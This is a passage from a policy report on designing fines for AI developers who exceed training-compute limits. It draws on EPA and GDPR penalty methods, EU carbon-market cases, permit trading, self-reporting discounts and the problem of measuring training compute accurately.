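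The estimated gain is the best base in theory, because the fine has to exceed it. But it would be hard to prove, since the regulator would have to estimate how much more revenue the model earned than a slightly smaller one that was never built would have, while the developer argued that the extra compute had achieved nothing. The gain could still be useful for setting a minimum. The law could impose the larger of the scheduled fine and a multiple of whatever gain the regulator can prove, so that the schedule wouldn't cap the fine for an unusually profitable breach.

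Cost is easier to establish, but it can still be disputed. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) describes several ambiguities in what should count towards a model's cost and compute, and looks for accounting rules that are hard to game and don't discourage responsible risk management. With a published market price, as in SB 1047, only the quantity of compute would need to be settled.

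The price still changes over time. Clark, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, estimated that 10^26 FLOP would cost $119 million on Nvidia's older A100 chips and $69 million on the newer H100s, partly because the H100 can train with less precise numbers. He would add 50% for bugs and failed attempts, which brings the H100 figure to $104 million, close to the price in the running example.

If prices fell as much as they did between Clark's two chips, a $1.5 billion fine would drop to about $875 million, while the gain from the breach would stay the same. A fine set as a multiple of market cost therefore becomes too low unless someone keeps raising the multiple.

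A rate fixed in dollars per FLOP avoids this problem but has others. Suppose the rate is $5 billion per 10^27 FLOP of excess, so that the penalty in the example is again $1.5 billion. If the regulator later raises the limit fourfold, a 30 per cent excess will incur a $6 billion penalty. If it instead halves the limit because better algorithms have made each operation more productive, the penalty for a 30 per cent excess will be $750 million. With logarithmic returns, the gain from 30 per cent more compute would still be $2.3 billion before costs in every case.

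A rate in dollars per percentage point of excess compute, adjusted for inflation, would stay suitable for longer because it doesn't depend on chip prices or change when the limit moves. The regulator would need to revise the rate only after learning more about what a lead in AI is worth.

Better algorithms reduce penalties more when rates rise steeply. Sammet and Wale imagine a fee of a trillion dollars on any model large enough to be dangerous. If someone then learns to build an equally dangerous model at half the size, a linear fee falls to $500 billion, which is still prohibitive, but a steeply curved fee might fall by a factor of a million. The banded schedule has a milder form of this weakness. Suppose a developer wants a capability that takes 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, and a new method reduces this to 1.2 × 10^27. The developer's fine falls by 86 per cent under the banded schedule, from $3.5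 billion to $500 million, and by 60 per cent under the constant rate, from $2.5 billion to $1 billion. In both cases the regulator would have to lower the limit to restore the original protection.

### Letting developers pay to exceed the limit

So far the fine has been a way of preventing any excess. A regulator could instead set a fee and let developers decide how much compute is worth paying for. In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman worked out when a price does better than a quantity limit, given that the regulator doesn't know exactly how firms value the activity. In a simple version of his result, the advantage of the price is

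σ² × (c − b) / (2c²)

Here σ² measures the regulator's uncertainty about the value of compute to developers, c is how quickly the value of an extra unit falls as they use more, and b is how quickly the harm from an extra unit rises. If harm rises faster than value falls (b > c), the result is negative and a quantity limit is better. A wrongly set price leads developers to use more or less compute than intended, which does the most damage when harm rises steeply.

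In the running example, a developer that is certain to pay would exceed the limit by 75 per cent if the fee were four times the market cost, by 46 per cent if it were five times, and by 25 per cent if it were six times. Since the earlier estimates of the right multiple ranged from 5 to 18, a regulator that relied on a fee would have very little control over the size of the largest run.

This favours a firm limit if danger rises sharply somewhere above the limit. However, nobody knows where that point is, and this uncertainty spreads the expected harm over a wide range of compute, so b may be smaller than a sharp rise would suggest. A fee would be easier to defend if the limit were well below any plausible danger, but most people who propose hard limits have a different situation in mind.

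In 1976, Marc Roberts and Michael Spence proposed combining tradable pollution permits with fees and subsidies. Firms would pay a fee for any pollution beyond their permits and receive a smaller subsidy for permits they didn't use. If permits became unexpectedly expensive, firms would pay the fee instead, so the fee would cap the permit price. The combination can't do worse than permits alone, because a regulator can always recreate a permit-only system by making the fee prohibitive and the subsidy zero.

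The safety valve seems less valuable for training compute than for power plants. A plant that runs out of permits in a cold winter may have to cut off its customers, whereas a developer that reaches the limit can stop training and sell the model it has. A low first band already lets developers pay for a slight overshoot, which may be worth allowing.

### Permits that developers can trade

With tradable permits, the regulator needs to fine developers only for compute not covered by a permit. Stranlund (2007), in *The regulatory choice of noncompliance in emissions trading programs*, shows that a firm complies fully if the expected fine for its first uncovered unit is at least the permit price. If a permit for one point of compute costs $50 million and the chance of detection is 50 per cent, the fine must be at least $100 million per point.

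Stranlund also compares constant and rising rates. In his model, the fine for a violation v is φv + γv²/2, so the marginal rate starts at φ and grows by γ with each further unit. With a permit price P and a detection probability d, the firm chooses a violation of (P − dφ) / (dγ). Suppose P is $50 million, d is 50 per cent, φ is $60 million and γ is $2 million. The firm will exceed its permits by 20 points, where the marginal rate reaches $100 million. If the regulator had charged $100 million from the first point, the firm would have complied, with the same amount of monitoring and no fines to collect. Stranlund proves that for any rising schedule that tolerates some violations, some constant rate meets the same overall target at lower cost, and it needn't be higher than the marginal rate firms already faced. He knew of no emissions trading programme that used rising rates.

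The result is a serious argument against the banded schedule, but it relies on assumptions that may not hold for AI. Stranlund assumes that the regulator measures each audited firm without error and that firms never exceed their permits by accident. He also assumes a competitive permit market, whereas a handful of large AI developers could push the price up or down. A constant penalty rate, with a narrow band of lower penalties for mistakes, keeps most of the savings he describes.

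The fine can also be tied to the market price of permits, so that the regulator doesn't need to estimate what they are worth. Stranlund cites an American proposal, Clear Skies, that would have set the fine at three times the latest auction price and deducted the excess from the offender's later permits. A firm that is caught would then lose the value of four permits for each unit of excess, so it will comply as long as the chance of detection is above 25 per cent.

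In a laboratory experiment by Murphy and Stranlund, subjects predicted to buy permits tended to violate more than those predicted to sell them, although in theory both groups should comply equally well. An AI regulator with few auditors might therefore start by auditing developers that need more permits than they received.

#### Proposals for AI permits

Recent proposals for compute permits contain little detail about what happens to a developer that holds too few. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) want to make AI more energy-efficient and open to smaller companies. They would limit inference, the computation a model performs for its users, because they consider a general cap on development harsh and unrealistic. Each company would receive free allowances equal to its output multiplied by an efficiency benchmark and an "assistance factor", and could sell or save any it didn't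 use. Because allowances grow with output, the scheme restrains energy per operation more than total computation.

Bornstein and Bedi say that a company that used too much compute would be "harshly penalized and taxed", but they give no rate. Their mathematical model leaves out violations and requires that a company's use and sales together stay within its allowance. In the model, a company values x operations at −x^(−k), so each further operation helps less, and it pays a for each one. It performs (k/a)^(1/(k+1)) operations without permits and (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)) when permits are priced at b. If k is 1 and a permit costs three times as much as the operation itself, use falls by half.

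Stranlund's condition shows, as that requirement does not, that a company could sell its permits and run without them if the expected fine were only as large as the cost of an operation. Use would then fall by 29 per cent instead of 50. As every company tried to sell, the permit price would fall to the expected fine, and the real limit would be whatever the regulator enforced.

In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026), Christoph proposes permits for high-stakes training runs. A regulator would cap the total compute for such runs, and independent evaluators would set a risk multiplier for each developer. If a careful developer's multiplier were 0.8 and a careless developer's were 1.5, they would need permits for 1.04 × 10^27 and 1.95 × 10^27 FLOP respectively for a run of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. Enforcement would rely on random audits and "escalating penalties", but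 Christoph doesn't give rates or explain whether the penalties would escalate with the size of the excess or with repetition.

Christoph's stated aim is to make compliance cheaper than evasion. Under his scheme, this means fining developers for missing permits rather than missing FLOP. With a multiplier of 1.5, a permit price of $50 million a point and a 50 per cent chance of detection, the fine has to be at least $150 million a point. Because the multiplier depends on a safety evaluation, a developer could also cheat by influencing that evaluation while reporting its compute honestly. Christoph acknowledges that developers might split their work to stay below the threshold and that "compute is not harm".

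A third version would limit the supply of chips. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) discusses a scenario called Plan A, in which countries cap the production of computing hardware and robots and auction permits that can be resold. According to the paper, this would probably be harder to evade than a tax on existing hardware, because a company has to buy the permit before it builds anything. A regulator could also seize an unlicensed data centre, unlike a finished training run.

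Trading has a drawback for any limit meant to prevent dangerous models. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it, so only the total matters. But if ten developers each had a permit for 10^27 FLOP, they might train ten moderate models, or one might buy all the permits and train a single model with 10^28 FLOP. The risk would probably differ even though the total compute was the same. A permit scheme would therefore need a separate ceiling on any single run, and the fine for exceeding it would need its own schedule, since no permit price would indicate what the excess was worth.

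### Payback in later compute

A regulator could deduct the excess from the developer's next allowance, as the EU does with fish quotas, instead of charging money. A deduction equal to the excess would limit the example developer's next run to 0.7 × 10^27 FLOP. An American programme for nitrogen oxides, which Stranlund mentions, deducted three times the excess as its main penalty. That rule would leave the example developer only 0.1 × 10^27 FLOP. The regulator could similarly lower Bornstein and Bedi's assistance factor for a company that broke the rules the year before.

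A rich developer can't buy its way out of payback, and the penalty keeps its value when chip prices fall. Because returns to compute diminish, the developer also loses more from a cut than it gains from an equal excess. By the gain formula, 30 per cent more compute is worth $2 billion to the developer, but 30 per cent less in the next run costs it about $2.8 billion. If the next run is a year away and the developer discounts future money at 10 per cent, a factor of 1 deters the breach when the chance of detection is above 78 per cent. A factor of 2 cuts the next run to 0.4 × 10^27, and the expected loss at 50 per cent detection is about $3.4 billion, well above the gain.

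These figures assume that the limit stays the same. If it rises fourfold before the next run, a deduction of 6 × 10^26 FLOP is only 15 per cent of the new allowance, and the expected loss falls to less than $400 million. The regulator should therefore set the deduction as a percentage of the next allowance instead of a fixed number of FLOP, so that a 30 per cent excess at a factor of 2 always reduces that allowance by 60 per cent.

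Deducting excess compute from a developer's future allowance has no effect if the developer plans no further large run, goes bankrupt or moves its staff to a new company. A deposit would help in those cases. The deduction also fails if the developer exceeds its reduced allowance and carries the excess forward again, so repeated breaches would also need a stop order or a fine. The hardest case is a model that gives its owner a lasting lead, for example by doing much of the research for its successor. The developer may then need less compute for its next run, and a smaller allowance would come too late to remove the lead.

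## How can a fine be adjusted to the circumstances of a breach?

A penalty schedule bases the fine on the size of the excess alone, so a developer that miscounted would owe as much as one that cheated. Most regulators also consider how a breach happened and what the offender did afterwards. The simplest way to account for these circumstances is to multiply the base fine by an adjustment factor.

### Which circumstances should matter

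Intent matters because only a developer that plans a breach weighs its gain against the expected fine. A fine for an accidental breach can only encourage developers to be more careful. Suppose a training run keeps crashing, and each time the developer restarts it from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), repeating some computation. If the developer planned to use 0.97 × 10^27 FLOP and forgot to count repeated work amounting to another 5 per cent, it would exceed the example limit of 10^27 FLOP by about 2 per cent. That would be negligent at worst. But if an engineer warned managers that the run had crossed the limit and they let it continue for another month, the breach would be deliberate.

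A developer shouldn't get a lower fine for failing to track its compute use. Under EPA's *A Framework for Statute-Specific Approaches to Penalty Assessments* (1984), officials consider how much control the violator had over events, whether it could have foreseen them and what precautions it took. Under the framework, ignorance of the law never reduces the penalty, because a reduction would encourage companies to stay ignorant.

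Concealment should raise the fine because it lowers the chance of detection. A developer might hide a training run by altering its chip logs, dividing the work among subsidiaries so that no single record shows the total, or recording training as customer use. If this cuts the chance of detection from 50 to 25 per cent, the fine has to double just to keep the expected fine the same.

The duration of a breach usually matters because the harm and the profit both grow with time. The regulator should count from the day the developer crosses the limit to the day it deletes the oversized model or puts it in secure storage, rather than counting days of training.

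A second breach suggests that the first penalty was too small to change the developer's behaviour. The developer might try to avoid a higher fine by having a new subsidiary carry out the next run. EPA tells its staff to be wary of such arrangements and to ask who in the organisation controlled the conduct. It also distinguishes similar violations from unrelated ones. The same distinction would be useful for AI limits, because a developer with many large runs has more chances to make an innocent mistake but should fix the cause after the first one.

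Three things a developer does after a breach could lower its fine:

- It could report an excess that the regulator might never have found.
- It could cooperate with an investigation, for example by handing over complete logs and making its engineers available. This saves the regulator time and money even if the regulator already knew about the breach.
- It could repair the breach by returning to the last checkpoint below the limit and deleting every later version.

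Repairing a breach removes most of the gain, but perhaps not all. Engineers will remember what they learned from the extra training, and they may already have used the larger model's outputs to train another model.

The fine should rise with the profit from the breach, since a fine smaller than that profit won't deter developers. Evidence of profit could include sales of the model, customers who switched from a rival, and research that the model carried out for its owner.

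Ability to pay has nothing to do with how serious the breach was. A regulator might still reduce a fine that would bankrupt a start-up, because bankrupting it would bring in little money and remove a competitor from the market. However, if poorly funded companies could count on smaller fines, a rich company could set one up to carry out its riskiest training runs.

### How the EPA builds a fine

EPA's framework is guidance for its separate programmes on air, water and so on, each of which writes its own detailed policy. Officials work through these steps:

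1. They estimate the economic benefit of the violation. For a delayed expense, such as pollution equipment bought late, the rule of thumb is 5 per cent of the cost per year. For an expense the company avoided altogether, it is the whole amount less any tax savings. If the company sold something it couldn't legally have sold, officials estimate the net profit from those sales.
2. They add an amount for the gravity of the violation. This depends on the actual or possible harm, how important the broken rule is to the whole system, and whether the regulator can get any missing data elsewhere. Officials can also add more for a large company that would otherwise barely notice the penalty.
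3. They adjust the total for the circumstances, and can adjust it again during settlement talks if new evidence appears.

An oversized AI model is most like the banned product in the first step, so the benefit would be the profit from the extra training.

The adjustments in the third step normally apply only to the gravity amount. A company can therefore be careful, cooperative and sorry, and still lose everything it gained from the violation. EPA suggests these ranges for ordinary cases:

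| Circumstance | Change to the gravity amount |
|---|---|
| Wilfulness or negligence | Up to 20% either way |
| Prompt reporting, or failure to cooperate | Up to 10% either way |
| Prompt correction of the problem | Down by up to 50% |
| First repeat of a similar violation | Up by as much as 35% |
| Further repeats | Up by as much as 70% |
| Other unusual facts | Up to 10% either way |

Officials may go beyond these ranges, but they must record their reasons, and auditors will examine the decision. The discount for prompt reporting is meant for reports that the law didn't already require.

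EPA officials may make an exception to recovering the whole benefit if it is below about $10,000, if a court is very unlikely to award it, or if paying it would close a business that the public has an important interest in keeping open. A company that says it can't pay has to prove it. Officials then consider instalments, public service projects or making the owners share liability, and they cut the fine only as a last resort. An AI developer's public service project might be to give outside safety researchers free use of its chips.

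The framework is more than forty years old, but the EPA still uses it. The agency's penalty policies take account of the seriousness of the breach, the violator's good faith and any economic benefit from the breach, and it updates them for inflation every two years (EPA, 2022).

For a compute limit, the method's main weakness is that it doesn't divide the benefit by the chance of detection. A developer with a 50 per cent chance of escaping detection would still gain on average from a breach if the fine equalled the benefit plus a small gravity amount. EPA suggests that officials could raise the gravity amount where violations are widespread, but a compute regulator would want to deter the first violation.

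### The European approach

European data-protection authorities have more freedom. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets maximum fines and lists what authorities must consider. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings these authorities together, explains how to apply that list in five steps in the EDPB's *Guidelines 04/2022 on the calculation of administrative fines under the GDPR* (2023):

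1. Identify the conduct and decide whether it amounts to one infringement or several.
2. Choose a starting amount from the type of infringement, its seriousness and the company's turnover.
3. Raise or lower that amount for the company's past and present behaviour.
4. Check the legal maximum, which no increase may exceed.
5. Ask whether the result is effective, proportionate and dissuasive, and adjust it again if it isn't.

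If the EDPB's method for GDPR fines were applied to compute limits, the first step could decide whether two oversized runs count as one breach or two. Intent and duration would affect the starting amount in the second step, while repetition, reporting, cooperation and repair would belong in the third. Unlike EPA's method, the EDPB's has no separate step for recovering the profit. According to *EDPB issues Guidelines on GDPR fines*, a summary by the law firm White & Case, authorities can reduce a fine for inability to pay only in exceptional circumstances.

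The European Data Protection Board calls calculating a fine "no mere mathematical exercise". It wants authorities to agree on their starting points and method, but not necessarily on the final amounts. An authority doesn't have to state its exact starting amount or how much each circumstance changed the fine, so a company can't work out in advance what a breach would cost. This may discourage a cautious company from treating the fine as a price, but a more optimistic one could assume that its fine would be small.

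Authorities may also set fixed fines for some types of infringement, and the EDPB recommends that they announce the amounts beforehand. A compute regulator could do the same for late reports and other minor breaches.

Article 101 of the AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 101* page, requires the Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of a breach, proportionality, appropriateness, and any commitments the company has made, including those in codes of practice. The text doesn't specify whether such commitments raise or lower a fine. A company would presumably ask for a lower fine if it had kept its commitments, though breaking them might justify a higher one. The Commission can fine a company only for an intentional or negligent breach. If the same rule applied to compute or capability limits, a developer that exceeded one despite taking every reasonable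 precaution would pay nothing.

Article 101 doesn't mention concealment, repetition, self-reporting, repair, profit or ability to pay. The Commission could consider most of these under gravity or proportionality, but a developer deciding whether to report a breach can't count on a lower fine for doing so.

The Commission's procedural rules for Article 101 fines contain no method for calculating a fine. The rules, set out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. They give a company at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings.

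The Commission's time limits for imposing fines could matter when a developer conceals a breach. The Commission has five years from the conduct, or from its end if it was continuing. Each step in an investigation restarts the five years, up to ten in total, not counting time spent in court. A developer that hid a training run above the limit for five years might therefore escape a fine if the law treated the breach as finished when training stopped. If continued use of the model were also part of the breach, the five years would begin only when that use ended.

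### Should the fine be automatic?

The EU carbon market takes almost the opposite approach and imposes a fixed fine for each tonne of emissions not covered by an allowance. In *Billerud Karlsborg AB and Billerud Skärblacka AB v Naturvårdsverket* (2013), Sweden's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether a national court could reduce the fine.

Two companies emitted 10,828 and 42,433 tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2006. On the deadline, 30 April 2007, they had enough allowances in their accounts to cover these emissions but had not surrendered them. They blamed the failure on an internal administrative breakdown. Sweden's environmental agency fined them 433,120 and 1,697,320 euros, at the introductory rate of 40 euros a tonne. The companies argued that they had done no extra harm to the environment and had not meant to avoid their obligations.

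The Court held that the penalty punished the failure to surrender allowances on time, whatever the reason and however many allowances a company owned. It also held that national courts couldn't reduce the amount on grounds of proportionality. The legislature had wide discretion because it was designing a complex new market, so judges should intervene only if its choice was clearly wrong or the burden on companies was wholly out of proportion to the benefits. A fixed penalty kept the accounts accurate, discouraged market manipulation and treated companies consistently across Europe. Companies had four months to prepare, and the 40-euro rate was only about twice the expected price of an allowance.

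The Court left room for force majeure, meaning unusual and unforeseeable events outside a company's control that made compliance impossible despite all due care. An internal breakdown wouldn't qualify. The Court also noted that governments could send warnings and reminders before the deadline. A compute regulator could similarly warn a developer when its reported compute reached, say, 90 per cent of the limit.

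A fixed fine also applies to companies in financial trouble. In *Sandra Bitter v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2015), the insolvency administrator of a German brickworks challenged the later rate of 100 euros a tonne. She argued that the company had stopped doing business before insolvency proceedings began, according to a summary by InforMEA, an environmental law database. The Court upheld the penalty, again because the legislature had broad discretion.

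Earlier in 2015, however, the Court limited when the automatic fine applies. In *Bundesrepublik Deutschland v Nordzucker AG* (2015), a German sugar refinery had reported 40,288 tonnes of emissions for 2005 but left out 2,673 tonnes from drying sugar beet pulp. An independent verifier approved the report, and the company surrendered enough allowances to match it. The authority found the error after the deadline. Nordzucker corrected the report and surrendered the missing allowances, but the authority still fined it 106,920 euros.

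The Court ruled that the automatic penalty didn't apply. The company had surrendered as many allowances as its verified report required, and a company acting in good faith couldn't predict what a later check would find. But each country must have other penalties for inaccurate reports, even verified ones, and its authorities must consider whether the company acted in good faith or fraudulently.

An AI developer could make a mistake much like Nordzucker's. A ministry had told the sugar industry that the carbon market excluded drying facilities but included certain boilers, and the refinery used its boiler partly for drying. A developer might similarly leave out the compute used to generate training data because it misunderstood which stages count. If an approved auditor had accepted the total, the reasoning in Nordzucker would favour a fine that depends on the circumstances. This would make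 the auditor's approval extremely valuable, so the regulator should probably choose the auditor instead of letting the developer look for a lenient one.

The case for discretion is in one respect stronger for compute than for carbon, because a compute limit might apply to only a handful of developers, so a regulator could examine each breach carefully. The carbon market covers thousands of installations, and examining every excuse would be slow and expensive. An automatic fine of over a billion dollars for a clerical error would also be much harder to defend than the fines in Billerud.

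On the other hand, these few developers would be rich and politically powerful, and an official with complete discretion over a billion-dollar fine would face strong pressure to reduce it. Courts can add to the uncertainty. Under Article 101, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, although the risk of an increase may discourage weak appeals.

The best compromise is probably to calculate the base fine automatically and publish a short list of adjustment factors with a fixed range for each, as the EPA does. The regulator would still have to judge whether a breach was accidental, but the fixed ranges would prevent a sympathetic official from reducing the fine to almost nothing. The EPA puts the burden of proof on the company that wants a reduction, and a compute regulator should do the same, because the developer holds nearly all the evidence.

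### How large should the discount for self-reporting be?

The discount for reporting a breach is easier to calculate than the others. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, compare an offender's options after a breach. If it stays silent, it pays a fine s with probability p, so the expected cost is ps. If it reports, it pays a smaller fine r with certainty. An offender that cares only about average returns will therefore report if

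r ≤ ps

In this reference's running example, which is not anyone's actual proposal, the base fine is $1.5 billion. A developer that doesn't report its breach has a 50 per cent chance of being caught, so it would pay $750 million on average. If it cared only about money, it would have no reason to report unless doing so cut the fine to $750 million or less. EPA's usual discount of 10 per cent of the gravity amount would be far too small to persuade it.

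Halving the fine in this way needn't weaken deterrence. Before the breach, the developer expects to lose the smaller of r and ps, and both are $750 million. It will commit the breach if it expects to gain more than that, as it would without the discount. The regulator also saves money because it doesn't have to investigate developers that report. If there were ten developers and four reported a breach, the regulator would need to audit only three of the other six, instead of five of all ten, to maintain a 50 per cent chance of detection.

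A deeper discount for self-reporting weakens deterrence. If the fine after self-reporting were $375 million, any developer that expected to gain more than that could breach the limit, report itself and keep the difference. The penalties would no longer deter breaches with expected gains between $375 million and $750 million. A fine of $375 million would be the right amount only if the chance of detection were 25 per cent.

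A large discount for reporting a breach also gives developers less reason to guard against accidents. Suppose a better system for counting compute costs $50 million and would prevent a 10 per cent chance of accidentally exceeding the limit by 30 per cent. If the fine for a reported accident is $750 million, the system saves the developer $75 million on average and is worth buying. If the fine is $375 million, the system saves only $37.5 million, and the developer would do better to take the risk.

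The discount for self-reporting should apply only if the developer reports soon after discovering the excess and before an investigation begins. Otherwise, a developer could wait and report only once detection seemed likely, such as after a whistleblower came forward or the regulator announced an audit.

The regulator could instead keep the full fine for developers that report a breach and set a higher fine for those that don't. If it detects 50 per cent of unreported breaches, the higher fine would have to be at least $3 billion to make it worthwhile to report and pay $1.5 billion. This would deter larger breaches, but it wouldn't be possible if fines were capped at $1.5 billion. Under a low cap, the regulator could encourage reporting only by lowering the fine for developers that report.

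### Two versions of the running example

The adjustment factors here and the schedule used to set the $1.5 billion base fine are illustrative and not anyone's proposal. In both versions, the developer exceeds the limit by 30 per cent.

In the first case, the developer misunderstands which stages of training count toward the limit, discovers the mistake and reports it promptly. The regulator halves the fine because the developer reported the breach, and again because the breach was accidental. This gives a factor of 0.25 and a fine of $375 million.

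In the second case, the developer has broken the limit before, and this time it hides the extra training in a subsidiary. The regulator applies a factor of 2, so the fine should be $3 billion, or 6 per cent of the developer's turnover. But if the ceiling is 3 per cent, as in Article 101, the fine can't exceed $1.5 billion.

The first fine lets a developer that keeps the model profit from the breach, even though the amount looks reasonable for an honest mistake. The developer gains $2 billion from the excess and is still $1.625 billion ahead after paying. EPA's method avoids this because adjustments don't normally reduce the part of the fine that recovers the benefit of the breach. The next table compares the two approaches, assuming a gravity amount of $1 billion and adding up EPA's ordinary percentages. It also assumes that a developer gains nothing if it returns to an earlier checkpoint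 before using the model.

| Circumstances | Multiplying the base fine | EPA's method: benefit + adjusted gravity |
|---|---|---|
| Accident, reported, model rolled back before use | $375 million | $0 + $200 million = $200 million |
| Accident, reported, model kept | $375 million | $2 billion + $700 million = $2.7 billion |
| Concealed repeat, model kept | $3 billion | $2 billion + $1.65 billion = $3.65 billion |

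EPA's method gives a developer that makes a mistake a very strong reason to roll back the model, whereas multiplying the fine gives it no reason to do so. A regulator that prefers to multiply could fix this by granting the low factor only to developers that delete the excess training, or by never setting an adjusted fine below the remaining profit. For larger breaches, either approach would need a ceiling higher than $1.5 billion.

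The ceiling causes a different problem in the second version, where it limits the developer's fine to $1.5 billion, the same as for a first breach that it made no attempt to hide. Once the developer has decided on a 30 per cent excess, the fine therefore does nothing to deter it from trying to hide the breach. For this developer, the ceiling starts to limit the doubled fine at an excess of 22.5 per cent, where the base fine is $750 million.

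Even the full $3 billion fine wouldn't be enough to deter a breach worth $2 billion if the chance of detection were 50 per cent, because the expected fine would be $1.5 billion. If concealment halved that chance, the expected fine would fall to $750 million, the same as for an open first breach with a 50 per cent chance of detection. The factor of 2 would then offset the effect of concealment on detection, leaving no extra penalty for repetition.

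Legislators could set a higher maximum fine for concealed or repeated breaches, or make filing a false compute report a separate offence with its own maximum. The regulator could also deduct the excess compute from the developer's next allowance, and the limit on fines wouldn't restrict this deduction.

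## How accurately can excess compute be measured, and how should fines allow for error?

The $1.5 billion base fine assumes that the developer in the running example used exactly 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. (The example and its fine schedules were made up for this report.) In practice, developers estimate the total from other records, and two careful people can get different answers. An error of 10 or 20 per cent makes little difference to a trigger threshold, which only has to pick out the largest models. But if a regulator fines developers for each percentage point over the limit, the same error can change the fine by hundreds of millions of dollars.

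### Two ways to estimate training compute

The hardware-based method starts from the chips:

compute = number of chips × training time × rated speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their rated speed that the chips actually reach, often around 40 per cent in large training runs. The other method starts from the model and its data. For an ordinary language model,

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

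Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which is a fragment of text such as a short word. The model uses about two of these to make a prediction, and the training software uses about four to work out how to correct the model.

Meta published enough about its Llama 3.1 405B model to try both methods. The model has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta also reported using 30.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, each rated at about 989 trillion operations per second. At 40 per cent utilisation, that comes to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, or 16 per cent more. Neither figure is clearly wrong. The chip-hours may include restarts and other work that the formula leaves out. Meta's reported utilisation also ranged from 38 to 43 per cent, and that range alone gives hardware estimates from 4.2 to 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

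Utilisation is usually the least reliable number in the hardware method. If the true figure is 35 per cent and someone assumes 40, the estimate is 14 per cent too high. The model-based formula is inaccurate mainly for unusual designs. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so counting them all can make the estimate many times too large. The formula also ignores some extra operations that long documents require.

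*Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, compares 23 pairs of estimates. The two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, and the gap varied a lot from model to model. Epoch AI made the estimates, presumably from published details, so developers with full logs should produce more accurate ones.

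The study recommends that developers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product). When the figures differ by a factor of 1.4, the mean is within about 18 per cent of each, but it could be further from the true value if both figures are wrong in the same direction.

A gap of that size could change the outcome of the running example. If the hardware method gives 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP and the other method gives a figure 1.4 times lower, the second estimate is 0.93 × 10^27 and the geometric mean of the two is 1.10 × 10^27. The excess is 30 per cent, zero or 10 per cent, depending on which figure the law uses. Erben and colleagues argue that regulators can tolerate such errors because compute thresholds work on a scale of factors of ten. A fine for each percentage point of excess, however, depends on much smaller differences.

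### What belongs in the total

Even with perfect logs, developers and regulators could disagree about which computation to include. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the European Commission's guidelines take the same broad approach as the AI Act's recital, counting the computation used for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training data that a model writes).

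Erben and colleagues would count less synthetic data. They include computation that directly changes the final model's parameters or creates training material from the model's current state. They would not count a dataset that another developer could reuse. For example, they would count the games that AlphaGo Zero played against itself to learn the board game Go. The program used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to work out each move and only about 10^11 to learn from it, so leaving out the games would miss more than 99 per cent of the computation.

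Reinforcement learning works in a broadly similar way for language models, which write many attempts at a problem and then learn from the scores. This used to take relatively little compute. The study estimates that one stage of fine-tuning for Llama 3 took about 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training, but that the later stages of training for DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model, took about 20 per cent of the total. If a limit left out the compute used to generate these attempts, developers could do a growing share of their training without counting it.

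A developer may train a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. Suppose the teacher took 0.9 × 10^27 FLOP to train and the student 0.4 × 10^27. Each is under the example limit, but together they come to 1.3 × 10^27. Adding all of the teacher's training compute to the student's total seems fair if the teacher had no other use. But if the developer used it to train ten students, the regulator would count the same computation ten times.

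Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, suggest allowing for the compute that such reuse saves, which they put at up to about tenfold. They would also allow for a saving of 20 to 76 per cent when a developer enlarges a trained model instead of starting again, so an enlarged model that took 1.0 × 10^27 FLOP would count as between 1.25 × 10^27 and 4.2 × 10^27 FLOP. They acknowledge that these estimates come from experiments other researchers designed for different purposes. Estimates this imprecise might help a regulator choose which models to examine, but a developer could easily dispute a fine based on them.

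Hardware records include computation from discarded runs. Any of it that contributed nothing to the final model arguably shouldn't count, since the limit exists to restrain that model's abilities. If a quarter of the 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in the running example went into discarded runs, the remaining 0.975 × 10^27 would be lawful. The developer should have to document any computation it wants to exclude, because engineers sometimes return to work they had abandoned.

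Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning towards a model's total compute only if it took more than 15 per cent of the original training compute. They chose this figure because they find a statistically significant improvement in performance, of about 2 per cent, once fine-tuning reaches 14.4 per cent. They wrote the rule for President Biden's trigger threshold, but under a compute limit it would make the measured total jump. If the limit were 10^27 FLOP, a developer that used 0.95 × 10^27 FLOP in pre-training could add 15 per cent in fine-tuning and remain below the limit, because the fine-tuning would not count. With slightly more fine-tuning, the whole amount would count, and the developer would be 9 per cent over.

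According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's compute. This higher threshold determines who is responsible for the modified model, and it would be a poor rule for deciding how much of a developer's own fine-tuning to count.

Number formats are another source of error. Chips can work faster with less precise numbers, and the H100's rated speed is about twice as high for 8-bit numbers as for 16-bit ones. A developer that switches to 8-bit numbers may therefore double its FLOP count in the same chip-hours. If the regulator multiplies the chip-hours by the wrong rating, its estimate will be off by a factor of two.

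The last dispute is whether compute used for safety work should count toward the total. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, by Casper and colleagues, proposes seven principles, partly to avoid discouraging responsible risk reduction. Compute used only to test a model for dangers should probably not count, because a developer close to the limit might otherwise test less.

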